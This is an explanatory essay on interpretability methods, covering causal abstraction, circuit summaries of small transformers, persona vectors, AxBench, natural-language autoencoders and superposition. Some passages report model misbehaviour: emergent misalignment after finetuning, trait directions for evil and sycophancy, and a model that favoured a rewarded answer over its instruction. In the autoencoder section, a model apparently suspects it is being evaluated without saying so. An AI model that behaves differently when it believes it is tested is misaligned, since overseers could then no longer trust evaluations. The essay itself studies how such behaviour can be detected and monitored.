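Jonas and Kording chose six components because six gave the most interpretable results, and they showed the clearest matches out of 150 pairings. The matches are still probably real, since a clock sets the pace for the whole chip and many transistors should follow it. But a person who knew only these components would not know that the chip can add, let alone how. Jonas and Kording point out that neuroscientists often take this kind of match as a sign that a variable matters to the brain.

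They blame this partly on their data, since a chip that is only starting up three games uses few of its abilities. They add that NMF combines transistors linearly and looks for one flat set of components, whereas the chip is nonlinear and has parts within parts. Above all, they say better theories would have helped, because they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained any. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise concludes that data were plentiful but a prior theory of which structures do what was missing.

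Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* proposes testing the chip one module at a time, then using the wiring diagram to combine the results into a description that would satisfy an engineer. This requires knowing where the modules are, and according to the article, nobody knows whether the brain has such a structure. A neural network may not have one either, since it is produced by training rather than by a designer who wanted others to understand it. The chip therefore shows that these methods can fail even with perfect data, but not that they will fail on every network.

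### From transistors to an adder

Engineers successfully summarise the chip using components such as the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. In a simple design, two transistors sit one after the other between the output wire and the ground. If both conduct, they pull the wire down to 0. Otherwise, the wire stays at 1. Calling this circuit a NAND gate leaves out the voltages and currents, but engineers can still use the description to predict what happens if someone tampers with the parts. Forcing the first transistor on, as Jonas and Kording did, is the same as fixing the first input at 1, so the gate then outputs the opposite of its second input.

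Engineers combine gates into adders. The smallest kind, a half adder, adds two bits, a and b, and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. Since 1 + 1 is 10 in binary, two 1s should give a carry of 1 and a sum of 0. Four NAND gates and an inverter are enough:

n = NAND(a, b)
p = NAND(a, n)
q = NAND(b, n)
sum = NAND(p, q)
carry = NOT n

Two possible summaries of this circuit both use a variable K, which is 1 when a and b are both 1. In both, the carry equals K, but the sum is computed differently. In Summary 1, the sum is 1 if at least one input is 1 and K is 0. In Summary 2, the sum is 1 if the inputs differ, and it does not depend on K. Both summaries give the correct outputs for all four possible inputs, so recording the circuit's normal inputs and outputs could not distinguish them.

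The circuit stores the opposite of K in wire n. We can test the summaries by setting a to 1 and b to 0, then forcing n to 0, the value it has when both inputs are 1. Then p and q are both 1, the sum is 0 and the carry is 1. Summary 1 predicts this sum and carry, but Summary 2 predicts a sum of 1. The table gives the result of reversing K for each input.

| Inputs a, b | K forced from → to | Circuit's carry, sum | Summary 1 | Summary 2 |
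|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 → 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 → 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 → 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 → 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Summary 2 describes this circuit's outputs perfectly but is wrong about how the circuit computes them. It would be correct for a half adder that computes the sum and the carry with separate gates.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, turn this kind of test into a general definition. Let L be the detailed system and H the summary. A function τ translates states of L into states of H, and a second function ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The summary is valid if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

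τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i).

In words, changing the parts and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then changing the corresponding variable of the summary. In the simplest case, called constructive abstraction, each variable of H stands for its own group of parts, and no part belongs to two groups. Building such a summary takes three operations: leaving out some parts, merging others into groups, and merging values that have the same effect. Summary 1 leaves out p and q, and treats a range of voltages on wire n as a single value.

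For networks, they recommend interchange interventions. A researcher runs the system on one input, the base, but sets some part to the value it has on another input, the source. This avoids one weakness of ablation, because the part only takes values that the system can produce. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these tests in which the summary predicts the system's output. The half adder has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source. Summary 1 is right on all 16 pairs and Summary 2 on 11, or 69%.

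This second figure is fairly high only because K has the same value for base and source in ten of the pairs, so the intervention changes nothing. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which tested summaries of language models in this way, focused on pairs where the intervention changes the output. Summary 2 is right on only one of the six such pairs here.

A neural network can implement gates too. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task whose input is two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm stores whether each pair matches in a separate variable, then compares the two variables. In their hand-built network, two hidden neurons handle the first pair, x₁ and x₂, by computing ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both neurons output zero only if the objects match.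 Either one can output zero when the objects differ, so only the two neurons together are a valid component for whether the pair matches.

In one network that learned the task from examples, researchers found no groups of neurons that acted as the algorithm's variables. When they rotated the axes of a hidden layer, they found directions that did. Directions therefore described this network better than neurons or groups of neurons. The researchers showed this by intervening on the network rather than by measuring how well the directions reconstructed its activations.

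### How much freedom the translation can have

The rotation makes the test easier to pass, because a researcher can try many rotations and keep the best one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may use any reversible function instead of just a rotation, they can match any network to any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. In an experiment, they matched untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%.

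A flexible enough translation function can perform computation that the network does not. As long as different inputs produce different activations, the function can learn which activations to treat as which value of each variable. In the half adder, the translation was "K is the opposite of wire n", which is too simple to hide any such computation.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction means little without an assumption about how networks encode information. Assuming that the translation is linear avoids the problem they proved, but would miss anything a network encodes nonlinearly. They know of no principled way to trade the translation's complexity against its accuracy. Complexity is still somewhat informative, since simpler functions were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. They also cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that several algorithms can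 match the same network. Passing the test with a simple translation is therefore good evidence for a summary, but does not rule out all other summaries.

### Transformers that match brackets

Friedman and colleagues built the simplified models that a summary implies, ran them, and checked whether they behaved like the originals, rather than using interchange interventions. The inputs were strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket, as in ( [ ] ) { }. Such strings form a Dyck language. The brackets came in 20 types and were nested at most ten deep during training. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched.

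Earlier researchers had hand-written a transformer that solves this task in two steps. Its first attention layer calculates the nesting depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Its second attention layer finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings, and these seemed to learn something similar, although their first layer encoded more information than the hand-written version needs. Researchers therefore understand the trained models less completely than the chip. The trained models can still serve as a standard for checking summaries, because anyone can run them on any string and see what they do.

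The study focuses on the second attention layer. For the current position, attention computes a vector called a query, and for each position it can look at, a vector called a key. The more closely a key matches the query, the more attention its position receives. Keys and queries had 32 dimensions. Friedman and colleagues collected them from 1,000 training strings and simplified them in two ways:

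- With singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA, they found the main axes of the keys and queries and discarded the rest.
- With k-means clustering, they sorted the keys and queries into groups and replaced each one with the centre of its group.

A third simplification, which did not depend on the data, kept the keys and queries unchanged but gave all the attention to the best-matching position instead of spreading it over several.

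None of these tests provides evidence for or against studying single neurons, because the individual coordinates of keys and queries, like those of the residual stream, have no special status.

### Familiar and unfamiliar strings

Friedman and colleagues compared each simplified model with its original on four sets of 20,000 strings. One set had familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets but different bracket types. Two had unfamiliar patterns, one in short strings and the other in long strings, and the fourth had deeper nesting than in training. The researchers split the unfamiliar patterns by length because the familiar strings were short, and length alone could otherwise have explained a difference.

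On familiar patterns, the simplified model needed only four of the 32 dimensions to make the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the simplified model often disagreed with the original, which still chose almost every bracket correctly. Clustering had the same problem. A researcher who tested only familiar patterns might reasonably have concluded that the other 28 dimensions did not matter. On deeper nesting, the original was right about 75% of the time, and even with eight dimensions, the simplified model failed on some strings at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

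The errors suggest that the simplified models lost information about the exact depth. The leading dimensions encode, among other things, whether the depth is odd or even, and the simplified models tended to choose a position that was wrong by an even number of places. This loss can go unnoticed on some strings. After ( [ ], the depths are 1, 2 and 1, and the next closing bracket must match the round one at depth 1. A model that picks the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth will be right. After ( [ { } ], the depths are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and the same model will wrongly pick the curly bracket at depth 3, which already has its partner.

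Giving all the attention to one position led to the opposite error. This simplified model matched the original well on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns, but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. The original sometimes fails even when it gives the correct bracket the most attention, because it also attends to other brackets. The simplified model gives those brackets no attention, so a researcher relying on it would overestimate how well the original handles deeper nesting. A simplification can therefore match the original on one new kind of input but not on another.

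### From brackets to computer code

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. Each transformer had four layers with four attention heads per layer, where a head is a unit of attention with its own keys and queries. The researchers simplified one head at a time with SVD and counted how often the prediction stayed the same in cases the original model got right.

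Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen in training. The difference was statistically significant at every number of dimensions tested (p ≤ 0.005), although the test used only three trained models. The difference was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and Java keywords. The most extreme case was a single head that helps copy names from earlier in the function. With this head reduced to 16 dimensions, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the unseen languages.

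The gap did not appear on Java functions with deeper nesting, possibly because other clues in human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next. In a task of translating instructions into commands, the gap was absent when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and small when the commands were longer than in training. All the models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part of each at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

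### Why a good fit does not show a shared mechanism

Two systems can give the same outputs for different reasons. Data can distinguish these reasons only if they include inputs or interventions on which the systems would behave differently. More data of the same kind do not help, since both summaries of the half adder fit every possible input.

Reading a variable out of a network's activations has the same limitation. *The Objective Decides* (2026) examined twelve models on a task solvable through either the relevant quantity or a shortcut that worked only on the training data. A decoder recovered the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve (R² = 1.00). On new data, six models were right every time and the other six only 14% of the time. The failing models contained the quantity but did not use it, like the neuron in the earlier four-neuron example that followed a component perfectly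 but had no effect on the output. A measure based on interchange interventions separated the two groups, and its correlation with accuracy on new data was 0.97. But because the models fell into two distinct groups, any measure that tells the groups apart would have a high correlation.

A defender of summaries can reply that researchers could use better ones. Friedman and colleagues fitted theirs only to training strings, and they acknowledge that including unfamiliar strings might narrow the gap. But researchers would need to know in advance which new inputs will matter. Even then, SVD might discard something important that the network represents only weakly, because it keeps the dimensions with the most variation. A summary can also be useful without matching the model on every input. If a researcher wants to know how a model handles ordinary Java, poor agreement on PHP doesn't matter unless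 someone uses the summary to predict what the model will do with PHP.

That condition is easier to meet if researchers measure where a summary stops working. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a limit on how much faithfulness a summary can lose on new data:

loss of faithfulness ≤ (2/γ) × ‖M(new) − M(familiar)‖.

Here M is a matrix containing the average product of each pair of activations, the double bars denote the overall size of the difference, and γ is a number that depends only on the familiar data. A researcher can therefore calculate the limit without testing the summary on the new data. In an artificial setting, the loss closely followed the difference between the matrices, with a correlation of 0.993. The evidence from real models is weaker. In two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, text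 from a different time period produced a smaller difference and a smaller loss than text from another domain or text designed to cause errors. A large difference allows a large loss but does not guarantee one.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used a stricter test on GPT-2, with inputs chosen to make the summaries fail. The summaries were sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild their input, and transcoders, which learn to reproduce what an MLP block does. A verification program calculated the maximum possible error, while attacks found errors that actually occurred. For the sparse autoencoder in layer 1, the largest error in any coordinate was below 1 on average, comparable to how much such inputs changed the model's own residual stream. In later layers, both the calculated maximum and the errors found by attack increased, arguably becoming too large for the summaries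 to allow a meaningful interpretation. Ordinary new text would probably cause smaller errors, since these inputs were the worst the attacks could find.

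## Whole activations summarised as one number or as text

Friedman and colleagues reduced each key and query to a few dimensions. Researchers can go much further and reduce a whole activation vector to one score, such as a rating of how dishonest a reply is, or to a short passage of text. Such summaries deal directly with behaviour people care about and can often predict or change it. There is much less evidence that they explain how the network produces that behaviour.

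### A direction from contrasting examples

The simplest way to find a direction for a property is the difference of means. A researcher records activation vectors from examples that have the property and from examples that lack it, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = (mean with the property) − (mean without it).

Suppose a layer has three coordinates. Two rude replies give the activations (5, 1, 4) and (3, 3, 6), and two polite ones give (0, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 1). The means are (4, 2, 5) and (1, 2, 1), so their difference is v = (3, 0, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives the direction u = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

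To monitor the model, the researcher multiplies each coordinate of a new activation by the matching entry of u and adds up the results. The average rude reply scores 6.4 and the average polite one 1.4. A new reply with the activation (2, 5, 3) scores 3.6, slightly closer to the polite average. The activation (6, 0, 0) also scores 3.6, although the two vectors have little in common. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of u to the activation while the model runs. Adding 5u to (2, 5, 3) gives (5, 5, 7) and raises the score to 8.6.

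The direction reflects everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the rude replies also contain more exclamation marks, and the third coordinate tracks them, the score partly measures punctuation. Researchers can match the examples more carefully, but only for differences they think of.

Researchers usually apply the method to the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary. Rotating the axes leaves every score unchanged, because the direction and the activations rotate together.

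### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated this method for character traits such as evil and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the procedure and tested it on other models. It works as follows:

1. A language model answers questions under an instruction to show the trait, and again under an instruction to suppress it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction.
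2. A second language model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the procedure discards replies that fail either test.
3. The procedure averages the residual stream at one layer over the words of each remaining reply, then takes the difference of means.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed the procedure for finished chat models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied it to OLMo-3-7B at 17 stages of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They found effective directions after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these also steered the finished chat model. The earliest directions were more than 70 degrees away from the final ones. Quite different directions can therefore bring out the same trait, so successful steering with a direction does not show that the model itself uses that direction.

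The effects were also modest. In one comparison, replies scored 1.6 out of 100 for evil without steering. Steering raised the score by 10 to 13 points on average, depending on the kind of text used to extract the direction.

A direction can also combine several traits under one name. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a language model to sort the evil replies into four kinds: harm as a means to an end, attacks in response to a challenge, harm justified by ideals, and cruelty for pleasure. The second and third kinds were rare throughout, partly because of the prompts, while cruelty for pleasure became more common early in pretraining. A single score for evil cannot distinguish a model that has become more manipulative from one that has become more cruel.

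Some results suggest that directions can be used to adjust a model's traits predictably and independently. In *PERSONA* (2026), scores on a personality questionnaire rose in proportion to the steering strength for every trait but one, and adding the directions for "outgoing" and "compassionate" together raised both extraversion and agreeableness. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) argues against this view. Some pairs of traits interfered with each other, and the standard procedure could not extract a direction for some other traits, although a direction taken from a related version of the model sometimes worked.

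### Predicting what finetuning will do

Finetuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, can have unexpected effects. For example, models finetuned on bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is known as emergent misalignment. Chen, Arditi and colleagues measured how far finetuning moved a model's activations along a trait's persona vector, and found that this correlated strongly with how much the model then showed the trait. They also proposed scoring training data on the same vectors to catch harmful datasets before training.

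Later work supports monitoring of this kind but suggests that one number is not enough. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tracked each model's movement along all seven directions during finetuning and used it to predict the share of misaligned replies. They counted a model as dangerous if that share was above 6%. On datasets that had not been used to set them up, the monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous stages of training and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

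Nghiem and colleagues also used PCA to combine the seven numbers into one, the first principal component, which accounted for 78.6% of the variance. However, two finetuned versions of Llama with almost the same score on this component gave misaligned replies 4.0% and 29.2% of the time. In Llama and Gemma, finetuning on harmless mathematics moved the activations in the same direction as finetuning on bad medical advice, but less far.

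Screening the data in advance is harder. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on 12 false facts, each presented in two ways. One dataset contained answers from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which it was true. The first caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Persona vectors distinguished both datasets from true ones but gave the two similar scores, so they detected the falsehood but didn't predict which dataset would cause more misalignment.

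Villegas-Suarez and colleagues got better results with a linear probe, in this case a direction trained to separate true statements from false ones. The more the finetuned model's activations still favoured the true fact, the more misaligned the model was. The correlations were 0.77 and 0.96 on two sets of questions, though one fact was a clear exception. This measurement requires an already finetuned model, so it cannot replace a check of the data.

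### AxBench: detecting a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared directions with simpler methods on 500 concepts in two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. The test passages included difficult cases, such as a related word used in another sense.

Wu and colleagues measured detection by the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), and is set to zero if any rating is zero. The table gives averages over two layers in each of the two models.

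| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (finetuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
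| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference of means detected concepts as well as any method, but a classifier that only counted words did almost as well without using the model's activations. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence about the network, since the concept may be obvious from the text.

The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was among the worst methods at steering. Choosing SAE features by their performance on the training examples greatly improved detection but not steering.

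For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, (s + n, n), where s is the strength of the concept and n is something unrelated, such as sentence length. The direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly, because (s + n) − n = s, but adding it to the activation also lowers n. The direction (1, 0) is better for steering, because adding it changes only s, but it detects the concept less well, because its score is s + n. Difference of means would find (1, 0) if n were equal on average in the two sets.

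The low scores for SAEs partly reflect bad labels. Wu and colleagues used labels generated by a language model, and a feature with the wrong label will fail a test of that label whatever its real effect. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) instead matched features to the topic tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several topics, SAE features then steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the original study. Prompting also improved with the new labels. It remained ahead, perhaps because developers train these models to follow prompts.

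### Text that has to rebuild the activation

A direction measures only the property its examples were chosen to show. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, but needs a dataset of questions and answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for this dataset by requiring the text that describes an activation to contain enough information to rebuild it.

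They make two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this description and produces an activation vector. If h is the original vector and ĥ the rebuilt one, the error is ‖h − ĥ‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error, and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors. The final score is

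share of variance explained = 1 − (average error) / (average of ‖h − mean h‖²).

Always guessing the mean scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The versions for Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to people, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to read a passage and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end. This training and a penalty for drifting too far help keep the descriptions readable. But the verbalizer therefore starts by imitating plausible guesses about a model's thoughts, before reconstruction has any influence.

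### How to tell whether the text is true

No one has a list of what an activation contains, so no one can check a description of it directly. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives this as the reason for scoring descriptions by reconstruction. Another option is to compare them with existing descriptions. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe single SAE features, and its best version agreed with the existing label a little over half the time for features sampled from the whole dictionary. They acknowledge that agreement does not establish correctness, because the labels are themselves inferred from examples.

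Reconstruction is a stricter test, but a description could pass it because the two copies have developed a private code in which, say, the order of the sentences carries information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, the reconstruction score fell only slightly, so a code in the wording or order is unlikely.

Many of the verbalizer's specific claims about the input were false, and the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. On a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. This error may still help the reconstructor, because it points to the right subject. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and so were claims that recurred at several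 neighbouring words. These checks only cover claims about the text the model was reading. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects are harder to check, and they are the main reason for using the method.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of those claims by changing the model's activations. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect in this model.

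Adding anything related to mice might make a model write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model was told to give a random odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula rewarding even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. Because the edit did not mention odd numbers, this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up and did not recur in the public version of the model.

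They also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without mentioning it. Descriptions indicated suspicion in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never stated it. Descriptions also indicated suspicion in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate, as did steering the model away from the idea of being tested, while steering it towards that idea raised the rate.

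A verbalizer that merely recognised test-like text would also distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, and its output would also change with more realistic prompts. The steering result is harder to explain this way, but steering puts the idea of a test into the activations, so the result shows that the verbalizer can detect the idea there, not whether the model relies on it in normal use.

The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may draw conclusions that the model under study never drew. Sutter and colleagues proved a similar point about causal abstraction, showing that a sufficiently flexible translation can do the computation itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user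 for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found supporting evidence in training examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

### The case for top-down study

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave the study of directions a name and a rationale. They compared research on neurons and circuits to what they call the Sherringtonian view in neuroscience, which explains cognition through connections between individual neurons. They based their approach on the Hopfieldian view, which starts from patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Their method resembles difference of means, but applies PCA to the differences between pairs of activations. On questions designed to provoke common misconceptions, three Llama 2 chat models chose the right answer 32% of the time on average. The answer that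 scored highest on a truthfulness direction was right 57 to 61% of the time. The method did less well in AxBench, where it scored 0.712 for detection and 0.127 for steering.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that complex systems have huge numbers of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections, and that scientists usually understand them through collective properties. Meteorologists, for example, do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere. Language models also tend to keep working after losing a whole layer, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one of them.

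The essay's other main argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind cannot fully describe an advanced model. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte. If it were complete, a far simpler model should be able to do the same job. The explanation therefore has to leave out unusual cases, and those are often where the risks are.

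This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but a weaker one against explaining a single behaviour. An engineer can explain how a chip adds two bits without describing all its transistors. The argument also applies to directions, which discard far more detail than a circuit does.

The comparison with weather is also limited, because temperature and pressure are useful thanks to equations that predict their future values from their present ones, and persona vectors have no such equations. A persona vector gives a score, and experiments show how that score relates to behaviour, but the vector doesn't specify what will raise the score or how it will interact with other directions.

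### Control without an explanation

Zou and colleagues recommend testing four things about a direction: whether it correlates with the behaviour, whether changing it changes the behaviour, whether removing it stops the behaviour, and whether restoring it brings the behaviour back. They also warn that a direction that detects a property accurately may not control it, as AxBench later confirmed for linear probes.

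A direction could pass all four tests without revealing how the behaviour comes about. For example, the same direction might make replies rude in two models. In one, earlier layers activate it when the user is rude, and in the other, when the user asks for a rude reply. If the rude users in the tests are exactly the ones who ask for a rude reply, the two models will give identical results. They will behave differently when a polite user asks for an insult, but a researcher could predict this only by knowing what the earlier layers do.

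Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that safety requires knowing how a system functions as a whole, which studying it piecemeal does not show. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly requires a mechanistic explanation to describe causes inside the model and to be possible to prove wrong.

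Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that developers can make models safer by measuring and adjusting directions in their activations, without knowing the mechanism. That is reasonable while the link between score and behaviour holds. The link failed for the two presentations of the same false facts, where similar scores preceded different amounts of misalignment. Knowing the mechanism might have given some warning, but finding one can take a lot of work. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a study in which researchers spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that were involved in a single task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts accounted for less of the model's performance.

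## InceptionV1: a neuron that responds to cats and to cars

Researchers turned to directions, feature dictionaries and other summaries partly because they believed that single neurons were too tangled to interpret. The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that other researchers had summarised with neuron groups and activation atlases. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues described a neuron in layer 4e that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons that also had other functions, so that later neurons could recover it. In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew both interpretations.

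AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the earlier standard view of the cat-and-car neuron. As far as anyone could tell, cat faces, cat legs and car fronts had no feature in common, and the neuron just happened to respond to all three. Superposition was the leading explanation for this.

### The superposition argument

The argument starts from three premises:

- The network has a use for more features than it has neurons. A layer with a few hundred neurons may need to tell apart thousands of textures, parts and objects.
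- Features are sparse, meaning that only a few of them are active on any one input. Few pictures contain both a cat and a car.
- A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly orthogonal directions than it has dimensions.

The third premise is a mathematical fact. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). An n-dimensional space can hold at most n directions that are all orthogonal to each other. But two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is roughly 0.05 for a layer with 480 neurons. If small overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n.

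A network can therefore give every feature its own nearly orthogonal direction. The drawback is that one active feature looks like several others being slightly active, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference usually stays small when few features are active at once, and a nonlinear function such as ReLU can remove small amounts of it. If the extra features improve the network's performance more than interference harms it, training should favour this arrangement. Many neurons will then contribute to several features each, and a neuron that contributes to both a cat direction and a car direction will respond to both cats and cars.

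On this account, almost any two features can share a neuron if they rarely occur together, so a researcher would learn very little from seeing that cats and cars share one.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out whether training produces such arrangements. Its input x is a list of n feature strengths, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to recover it:

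h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i. The transpose Wᵀ reads the features back out along the same directions, and b is a list of constants. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

When every feature was always active, the model stored only the m most important features, at right angles to each other, much as PCA would. As features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. A version without the ReLU never stored more than m features, however sparse they were.

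With five sparse features and two dimensions, the model arranges the features' directions like the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, the entries of WᵀW are the cosines of the angles between them, which are 1 for a feature with itself, 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs. The table shows the model's output x′ when b is zero and the active features have strength 1.

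| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, ReLU removes the negative interference with features 3 and 4, and the neighbours 2 and 5 each receive 0.31. The squared error is 2 × 0.31² = 0.19. A model that stored two features perfectly and ignored the other three would have an average error of 0.6 on inputs with one active feature. Setting b to −0.31 would remove the remaining interference but also reduce output 1 to 0.69.

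The argument depends on sparsity because the arrangement fails when certain features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are active, the highest output is for feature 2, which is absent. If all five are active, their directions cancel and the model outputs zero for each, giving a squared error of 5, compared with 3 for the model that stores only two features.

The first number in h rises when feature 1, 2 or 5 is active and falls when feature 3 or 4 is active, so on its own it looks polysemantic. No nonlinear function acts on h, so this number is not quite a neuron in the sense used here. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition, but they thought it very unclear what would carry over from their toy models to real networks.

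### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Superposition is one possible cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. A neuron can also be polysemantic in a layer that has fewer features than neurons, if the features' directions do not line up with the neurons. In the earlier four-neuron example, neurons 2 and 4 responded to both A and B although there were only two components. A nonlinear function makes training favour directions that line up with the neurons, but only weakly if the features rarely occur together, because misalignment then causes few errors.

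A computation can require neurons that respond to more than one feature, even if the network has plenty of neurons to spare. For example, a network can multiply two numbers using the identity xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)². The neurons that approximate (x + y)² respond when either x or y is large.

A neuron may also detect a single property that the researcher fails to recognise. For example, a neuron that detects things that spoil quickly would respond to milk, cut flowers and vaccines, which could easily look unrelated. Or the researcher's tools may misrepresent what the neuron responds to.

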